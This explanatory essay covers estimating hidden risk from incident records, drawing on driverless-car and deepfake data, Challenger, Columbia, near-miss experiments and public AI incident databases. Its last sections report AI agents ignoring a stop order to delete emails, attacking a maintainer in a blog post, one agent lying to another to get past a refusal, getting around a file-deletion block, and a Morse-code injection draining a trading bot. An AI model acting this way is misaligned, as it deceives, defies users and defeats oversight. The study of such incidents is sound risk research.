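Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database has 12 of the second one's 40, or 30%. If those 40 are a fair sample of all incidents, the first database has 30% of the total, so the total is 60/0.3 = 200. In general, the estimate is

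N = a × b / m

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two databases and *m* is the number of incidents in both. Here the databases have 88 different incidents between them, so both have missed about 112. An overlap of 12 is small, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 120 to 265.

The 30% is also an estimate of detection and reporting combined, which is usually the unknown part of the observation formula. An analyst who recalculated it each year could see whether a rise in the count came from better reporting.

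The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose each database catches half of 100 famous incidents and 5% of 100 obscure ones. Each then has 55 incidents, and about 25 appear in both. The formula gives a total of about 120 instead of 200, so it puts the number of incidents in neither database at about 35, when it is really about 115. Incidents that nobody outside a company could learn about do not affect the estimate.

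The estimated total can also be too high. NASA's system excludes accidents, so comparing it with a list of accidents would show almost no overlap and produce an absurdly high estimate. Analysts must also recognise when two records describe the same event, which is difficult if names have been removed from one database. With three or more databases, they can test whether some pairs overlap too much, but this requires more data.

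### Driverless cars in the news and in official records

California allows a more direct check on news-based records because companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news stories. They describe the period from January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but it is only 74.

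The news-based record had between zero and four incidents a month, while the official one had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. Because news can take time to appear, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which was still not significant.

Small numbers explain part of this. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists reported one in twelve at random, the correlation would be only about 0.45. The observed correlation over 85 months was 0.123, with a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.33, so the news record probably tracked collisions less closely than a random sample of that size would have.

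The two records also differ in scope. The news-based one includes incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising the car. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from this difference rather than from journalists' choices. Matching individual collisions between the records would separate the two explanations, but the study compared only totals.

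Abraham and colleagues then used the level of incidents and the recent trend to sort each month into one of six phases of risk. In order, the phases are "no evidenced occurrence", rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic without effective controls, endemic with effective controls, and "rare and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

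Much of the disagreement between the news and official records was inevitable. The news record had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months fell in the first phase, which never appears in the official record. But in the other 39 months, the two records agreed on the phase only 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The official and news-based records diverged after Cruise, a driverless taxi company, suspended operations in October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based record rose slightly over the next six months, so anyone relying on it could have thought the danger was growing. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy coverage, though it was not statistically significant.

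For December 2020 to November 2024, the researchers could also calculate a rate per mile. The news record had 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The monthly count was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more danger, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Over four years, a slope of that size would roughly halve the rate, but the 95% interval also includes a rise of about 0.9 incidents per million miles. The data therefore do not establish that risk fell or that it stayed level. The rate is also less reliable because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

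### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

The study borrows its corrections from public health, where officials also have to act on late and incomplete counts.

The correction for delay estimates how many recent incidents have yet to appear. If a database usually has 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, and it has six for the month just ended, the estimated total is 6/0.4 = 15. Without this correction, the latest months almost always look safer than they were. For driverless cars, the average delay was 170 days. The correction assumes that delays stay much the same, and when few reports have arrived, it multiplies a small, noisy count. For their second case, deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier at five.

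The correction for exposure needs a stand-in if nobody measures the activity itself.

The researchers correct for attention using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". When searches rose by one standard deviation, recorded incidents rose by about 88%, but this link was not significant either (p = 0.121). Removing the effect of searches could also remove part of the danger from the estimate, because a real wave of harmful deepfakes would make people search for the word. The researchers made no such correction for driverless cars because, they argue, bursts of coverage are short and do not systematically bias reporting, but this is hard to accept given their own account of Cruise.

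### Deepfakes and a doubtful break

Deepfakes are images, video or audio in which AI imitates a real person. There is no official count of them, so Abraham and colleagues had to rely on the AI Incident Database, which gave them 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Recorded incidents stayed close to zero through 2022 and surged in 2023.

The researchers measured exposure by counting the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every 24 months. They then fitted a model to the monthly counts using this index, Google searches and a smooth trend over time, and looked for sudden shifts in what the model didn't explain. They found one in March 2022, after which the signal stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. They conclude that the risk jumped a year before the raw counts did.

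The study wrongly attributes the timing of the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Ecosyste.ms dates Roop's repository to May 28, 2023, 14 months after the break, and FaceFusion's to August 17, 2023. The study's own appendix describes Roop as the tool behind an explosion in 2023.

The date of the break is also unstable. A rerun with stars that lost their weight faster moved it to February 2022, and one with the original 24 months put it in September 2021. A finer division of the same data has the main jump in January 2023, which fits both the raw counts and the release of the tools much better. In every version, recorded deepfake incidents became more common sometime between late 2021 and early 2023, but these results do not support the claim of a year's advance warning.

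GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. People can star a tool without using it, use it without starring it, or make deepfakes with a commercial service that isn't on GitHub. The researchers also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so it can grow at most tenfold, even if use of the tools grew more. The choice of measure matters most at the end of the record. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate of any period in the finer division, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because stars had risen so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether each use of deepfakes had really become less dangerous or the index had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

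### Why the researchers want expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such model can determine the phase of risk by itself, and that expert panels should decide, using the model's output as one source of evidence. Public demand for such judgements is one of their reasons. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later a newspaper presented this as a study's finding.

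Experts can supply facts that incident counts lack, such as which companies were operating and where. They can also judge whether anyone is able to act. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days, but nobody can withdraw a deepfake tool that thousands of people have already copied.

To show how a panel might work, the researchers reasoned through the driverless-car record themselves. They removed the Tesla incidents, kept only those in California, and read the reports. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the record in June 2022, and the October 2023 accident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They consider this a success because the period of greatest risk fell between the last two dates.

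This was not a real test, because no outside panel took part and the researchers already had the official data when they chose the dates. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. A panel that made this assumption could notice a new fleet but would tend to overlook a bad software update, which is the kind of change an early warning needs to catch. In a better test, several panels would date each change in risk using only the news reports, and researchers would then compare those dates with collision reports the panels had never seen.

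## Why people misread the warnings they have

Experts can misread even a good record. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour conference call about the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA planned to launch the next morning, with a forecast temperature of 31°F. They had records of damage from earlier flights but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

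### The flights missing from the chart

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F, had the most O-ring damage, so some engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wanted to wait until it was at least that warm. Thiokol first advised in writing against a colder launch, but its managers reversed the advice while the engineers continued to object, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

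A chart of past damage played a large part in the discussion. It plotted the number of damaged O-rings against temperature, but only for the seven flights with damage. The points formed a rough U, with damage at both the cold and the warm end, so the group saw no evidence that temperature mattered. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought these contained no information. The Rogers Commission put them back:

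| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with O-ring damage would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. In *Challenger*, Cherry wonders whether people would have read even the incomplete chart correctly if one warm flight had had one damaged O-ring instead of two.

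The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data in 1989, using the 23 earlier flights with usable records. They used logistic regression, which relates the probability of an event to a measured quantity such as temperature. A basic version, for six O-rings per flight, gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

where *p* is the chance of damage to any one O-ring and *T* is the temperature in °F. That chance is about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. A damaged O-ring can still seal, and each joint had a second one behind the first, so the statisticians also had to estimate how often damage would lead to a leak through both. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

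The 13% risk estimate is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, but the pattern alone was a good reason to wait for a warmer day. At that risk, Challenger was likely to survive, and the managers would then have had one more successful flight to cite.

### Normalization of deviance

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, but nobody raised it at the review before the next flight. By March 1984, NASA was formally accepting some erosion. The calculated worst case was 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%.

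In April 1985, an O-ring in a different joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although an analysis had put the maximum at 0.070. Managers blamed a leak test and kept flying. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. On January 23, 1986, five days before the Challenger accident, someone marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system at Thiokol's request, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, told the Rogers Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

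Reviewers also concentrated on faults outside the range of past experience, so they could stop reviewing a fault because it had become common. When incidents are counted, by contrast, a more frequent fault is a stronger warning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from what they once considered safe, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes normal. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Vaughan's observation that people may puzzle over contradictory evidence but "usually succeed in pushing it aside".

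According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the official inquiry by the Rogers Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known about the danger and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan thought instead that most of them had followed the rules and sincerely believed each flight was acceptable. If she was right, replacing the managers would not have helped much. A limit on erosion that nobody could raise after seeing the damage might have helped, because the amount considered acceptable kept growing to match what inspectors found.

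Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the decisions to keep launching the shuttle to Russian roulette, since each safe landing made the next flight seem less risky. But 24 safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even if 1 flight in 25 ended in disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 38%.

### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. During the launch, foam insulation from the external fuel tank had struck the left wing and damaged its heat shield. Foam had come off on many earlier flights. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster, and NASA launched the next mission without fixing the problem. The board that investigated the accident saw the same pattern as with Challenger's O-rings.

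Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had pointed to the danger here, too, in a study of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that they completed for NASA in 1990 (Paté-Cornell, 2004, *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*). They overlaid maps of debris damage from the first 33 flights and found a cluster under the right wing, which they traced to loose foam on the tank. They also learned that technicians had found some poorly glued tiles. They estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight that a tile failure would destroy the shuttle, with 85% of that risk coming from 15% of the tiles.

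NASA raised the tile technicians' wages and used the map of critical tiles to plan inspections. But it thought the risk estimate was too high, because several later flights had lost no tiles. It asked a contractor to redo the analysis, and the contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of poorly glued ones. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Two more tiles then came off, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000.

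A count of one was hardly enough to justify cutting the estimated risk by a factor of three. Poorly glued tiles were a better precursor because technicians could find them before any fell off. The 1990 study was still only a partial warning of the Columbia accident, because Paté-Cornell had generally not examined the carbon panels on the wing's edge, where the foam seems to have hit first. The day after the accident, NASA asked her for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

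### Experiments on lucky escapes

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when that depended on chance. This is called outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated a classic test of it with more than 2,000 people, who read about a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation and rated it from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk was lower in the version where the patient died (2% instead of 8%). The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and a later round gave similar results.

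A near miss ends well, so outcome bias can make it look like a success. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes experiments in which students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a space project that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. They gave lucky managers and successful managers similar ratings, and both groups' ratings differed significantly from those of managers who had failed.

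Dillon and Tinsley tested whether knowing about near misses changes people's choices. In one experiment, students earned money by operating a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. They all saw the same failure data, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those students made riskier choices than the others.

Feeling safer after a near miss isn't necessarily irrational. If a safeguard worked, people can have good reason to lower their estimate of the hazard. But they learn much less about how well the system is protected if they escaped by luck. Study participants also seem to have felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure, which suggests that they were not simply learning from new data.

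Newswise reports that in a later study by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less flood insurance, or none, if they had previously escaped a flood by chance. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

How a near miss affects people's caution depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. People can also see the same event as a disaster that almost happened, and become more careful. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found in hurricane experiments that people took fewer precautions after hearing about a harmless near miss, but not after hearing about one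 with visible damage. Hearing about the harmless near miss made them more optimistic, but not more fond of risk.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which near misses made farmers more cautious and other research in which they made farmers less cautious. The experiments show that near misses can encourage risk-taking, but safety managers cannot assume that they always will.

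### Which near misses airlines learn from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether companies make the same mistake by comparing airlines' safety records with their earlier accidents and near misses. The data covered 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The study compared each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result.

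Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after near misses that seemed benign. KUER's *BYU, GU Research* (2016) gives examples of benign-seeming near misses, such as software glitches, nuisance warnings and a crew member falling ill. Peter Madsen recommends that airlines look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now treats as normal, which is close to Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance.

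The study does not show that airlines should have learned from every benign event. Airlines can learn little from a nuisance warning that could never contribute to a crash, and studying all such warnings would leave less time for the ones that matter. It is more useful to study events that seem benign but can lead to disaster, as foam loss did. Leaders can help people notice these events. BYU News describes a study of NASA which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance.

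### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely.

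The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 telling pilots how to respond. In December it estimated that, without a change to MCAS, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, which works out at about one crash every two or three years with the whole fleet flying. A US House committee published the analysis a year later. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, before the software was ready, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

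The estimate shows that an analyst can get a useful warning from a single accident if investigators understand how it happened. An expected 15 crashes was far too many, and the FAA agreed that MCAS needed to be repaired. The dispute is over whether the aircraft should have flown in the meantime.

The FAA's estimate of the crash rate made the wait look fairly safe. Only about 350 of the aircraft were in service in early 2019, roughly 7% of the planned fleet, so the estimate implied about a 1% chance of a crash in the four and a half months between the two accidents. The estimate was probably too low, though the second crash could have been very bad luck.

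One reason may be that the analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. By then, two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had crashed. If the assumption had applied to them, the chance of at least one crash would have been about 2%. Boeing had not told those pilots about MCAS, so the FAA had some reason to expect better results after its directive. But the FAA had a usable warning, and it relied on the directive to keep the danger low until the repair even though nobody had shown that crews could follow the instructions amid several alarms. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but they could not move the tail surface by hand and later switched the motor back on.

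### Signals that led to nothing

These stories all start from a disaster and work backwards. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes a claim by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they had studied. Looking only at disasters, which is called selection on the outcome, can't show how useful near misses are as a warning, because it leaves out the near misses that no disaster followed.

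Madsen told KUER that crews make at least one potentially dangerous mistake on 68% of commercial flights. If such mistakes are independent between flights, an investigator who examines three flights has a 97% chance (1 − 0.32³) of finding at least one mistake, whether those flights came before a crash or a safe landing.

Hindsight bias can make warnings seem clearer than they were at the time. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended thought that outcome had been more predictable than the others did. An investigator who knows which part failed may similarly find it hard to imagine how the warnings about it looked among hundreds of others before the failure.

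In *The Opportunity of Precursors* (2004), James Bagian, who ran patient safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, defends managers. He writes that people in any large project express doubts at the last minute, sometimes to avoid blame if it fails. A manager has to ask what data support each doubt, and a reasonable decision can still end badly.

The warnings before Challenger are harder to excuse missing than vague worries would be. Engineers named the part and the cause beforehand, and the flight record supported them. A NASA memo from January 1978 had already warned that a leak at the booster joint could cause "catastrophic failure". Hindsight may still exaggerate how clear the choice was, because the shuttle had hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy it. The foam loss on Columbia is harder to judge, because foam had come off so often without causing a disaster.

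### Why most alarms are false

A good alarm will usually be wrong if the danger is rare enough. Suppose 1 system in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Among 100,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

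Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged systems, or about 1.8%, are dangerous. Many people would guess close to 90% because they overlook the base rate, which is how common the danger was before the warning. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021) links risky choices after near misses to the same error. Ignoring the base rate can therefore make people too alarmed by a warning or too relaxed after a near miss.

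The alarm is still informative. A flagged system has a 1 in 57 chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 9,500 for one without a flag. Whether a 1 in 57 chance is worth acting on depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, acting pays when

*p* × loss prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

With these figures, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the loss prevented is at least 56 times the cost of a false alarm. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a check costs $100,000, the ratio is 10,000, so the owner should check every flagged system. If the only possible response is a $50 million shutdown, the ratio is 20, and the owner should not act on this alarm alone.

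A second test can provide enough evidence to justify a shutdown after an alarm. If the second test is as accurate as the alarm and its errors are independent, a system that fails both has about a 24% chance of being dangerous. A shutdown is then worthwhile if the loss from a failure would be more than about three times the cost of shutting down. The second test helps much less if one fault can make both give the wrong result, as the bent linkage on the DC-10's cargo door could do with the vent door and the warning light.

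### Alarms that people stop believing

The calculation so far assumes that people always respond to an alarm. Paté-Cornell argues that the alarm's threshold should also depend on how people react after a history of true and false alerts, and on how much they can do in the time it gives them. People may remove the battery from a smoke alarm that goes off too easily, but one that reacts too late leaves them no time to escape.

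Suppose the owners of the 100,000 systems can choose between the alarm above and a stricter one:

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Safe systems flagged | 4,995 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Dangerous systems dealt with if staff respond to every alarm | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous systems dealt with if staff respond to half the sensitive alarms and all the strict ones | 45 | 60 |

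The sensitive alarm is better only if staff respond to more than two thirds of its warnings. Their actual response rate has to be measured, because false alarms do not always destroy trust. PreventionWeb mentions an earlier field study that found no "cry wolf" effect.

The Department of Veterans Affairs chose a strict threshold for sending alerts. Bagian writes that its reporting system turned up enough problems to justify 100 alerts a day, but the department scored them by severity and probability and sent only three or four a month. Its leaders accepted that a problem they had decided not to announce might one day hurt a patient, and that people would then blame them.

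## What public records of AI incidents show

The Department of Veterans Affairs could choose which problems deserved an alert because its own staff sent in the reports. AI has no comparable system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted scheme for collecting near misses. California requires the largest developers to report the most serious incidents to the state, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law does not require anyone to publish those reports. People outside the companies therefore depend on news stories and users' online posts.

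### Three records built on the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so it covers near misses as well as accidents. People submit cases, and human editors decide which to include. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, this process produces better records but is slower and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

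The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news in many languages and separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it could have. The software picks up far more incidents than the editors of the AI Incident Database do. It found 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database has for the whole of 2025.

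A hazard in this sense is much looser than a near miss, and a single entry in the OECD list of incidents and hazards can represent no incidents or hundreds. One entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which is not an event in any AI system. Another, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers a news story about a British group that had counted more than 300 incidents in a month.

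The third record, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

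Severity ratings would be very useful for early warning, but they are hard to make reliable. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was low, at 0.31 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models had higher agreement than this with the experts' final, agreed ratings. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until the best model matched the experts, but they tested the new wording on the same 10 incidents.

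Changes to the classifier could also create false trends. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the Act's "high risk" level, and the current version puts 26% there. New incidents may explain some of the drop, but a change to the classifier's model or prompt could also lower the share.

### What the yearly totals count

The AI Index uses the AI Incident Database for its yearly totals. The 2026 edition gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, quote the 2023 figure from the edition before:

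| Year | Incidents | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | +56% |
| 2025 | 362 | +55% |

Under the Poisson model, the chance of a rise as large as the one from 233 to 362 is well under one in a million if the true rate stayed the same. A bigger worry than chance is that an incident enters the database only if a journalist covers it and an editor has time to process it. For driverless cars, the database's monthly counts barely followed the official collision reports.

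The editors' work has a large effect on incident counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026. Fifteen of them concern Kosovo, because stories about faked videos in its election led Atherton, who compiles the roundups, to search for earlier cases there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

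Many new entries also describe old events. Of the first 122 in that batch, only 41 are dated May to July, while 47 are from 2025 or earlier. One of the older incidents, in which Google's earthquake alerts failed to warn millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, entered the database more than three years later. The batch included at least 37 incidents from 2025, enough to raise the Index's total for that year by a tenth. Other counts for 2025 differ too, such as the 346 incidents counted by the news site Cybernews, as reported by TechRound (2026).

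2026 has no comparable total yet. The database added 109 entries from February to April, according to Atherton, bringing its six-month total to 257. That pace would give 514 in a year, but it reflects how fast the editors added entries, while the Index counts incidents by when they happened.

Entries also vary widely in how many incidents they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Three of those 12 entries each covered many people, and one of the three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold. Much of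 the increase in conversations probably came from what OpenAI chose to disclose.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

One way to allow for growing media interest is to divide the incident count by all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, a team from the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising but remained stable as a share of all the AI-related events it detected. The monitor's website describes a fall in that share. Incidents therefore seem to have grown roughly in line with AI news generally.

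The share of AI events in the news that are incidents can stay the same while AI becomes safer or more dangerous, because news stories are a poor measure of exposure. Suppose the monitor finds 100 incidents among 1,000 AI events in one year and 200 among 2,000 in the next. The share is 10% in both years. If people used AI three times as much in the second year, incidents per use fell by a third. If they used it 50% more, incidents per use rose by a third. A wave of stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, even if incidents per use didn't change.

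### What fraud and deepfakes say about catastrophe

Deliberate misuse is the largest category in these records. MIT AI Risk Repository finds that people caused about half of all reported incidents on purpose, and that the largest group of incidents involves malicious actors, mostly fraud and scams. The Cybernews count found deepfakes in 179 of its 346 incidents. Atherton sorts the 148 entries from May to July 2026 by theme:

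| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robots, driverless cars and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 12 |
| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of synthetic media | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
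| Public institutions and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

A scam in which a fake celebrity promotes an investment can ruin its victims, but one or two further failures would not turn it into a catastrophe. Fraud records show how quickly criminals adopt new tools, which matters for some kinds of large-scale misuse, such as an attack on a power grid. But these records are weak evidence about the risk of such misuse, because most fraudsters want money and have little reason to cause mass destruction.

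The 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity are closer to the failures that could become catastrophic. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. In one entry, an agent kept trying to delete a researcher's emails after she told it to stop. In another, someone used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The yearly total is almost useless as a warning about agents, because if this category had doubled while the others stayed the same, the total would have risen by only 7%, from 148 to 159.

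Changes in share can also mislead. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That could happen even if the number of such failures rose, because fraud was growing so fast. For example, if failures rose from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 200, their number would increase by 50% while their share fell from 40% to 30%.

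### Looking for scheming on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built a record focused on a more relevant danger. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. They also counted related behaviour that was either covert or in pursuit of such goals, but not both, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

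The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI along with scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5. They then used software to merge posts about the same event and checked the larger groups by hand.

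| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first check | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The study's summary calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", but the researchers had told the first model to let doubtful cases through, and only about 1 post in 205 had evidence strong enough to count.

Most of the 698 incidents scored near the bottom of the accepted range, with 516 scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, 29 scoring 7 and one scoring 8. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video, so Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, falsely told it that the transcript was for people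 with hearing impairments.

None of the incidents was catastrophic, and the harm was usually small or reversible. In one of the more serious cases, an agent asked to clear a cache wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain such cases better than scheming does.

This is nevertheless a better source of precursors than the news-based databases. An agent that finds a way around a block on deleting files has defeated a safeguard, and the same behaviour could be disastrous if the agent controlled something more important than files. Incidents also appear in this record sooner. The email deletion on February 23, 2026 drew 112 posts on X within 17 days, and the researchers merged these into one incident. The deletion entered the AI Incident Database at least two months later.

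### What the 4.9-fold rise shows

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. To test whether people were just posting more, they made two comparisons:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first check | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

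Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 and posts on the subject by a factor of 1.7, a ratio of about 2.9. A general rise in complaints about AI, or X returning more posts for every search, would not explain this difference, because either should have increased all three counts by about the same factor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the cause could be a greater tendency to scheme, wider use of agents, or a change in what people report.

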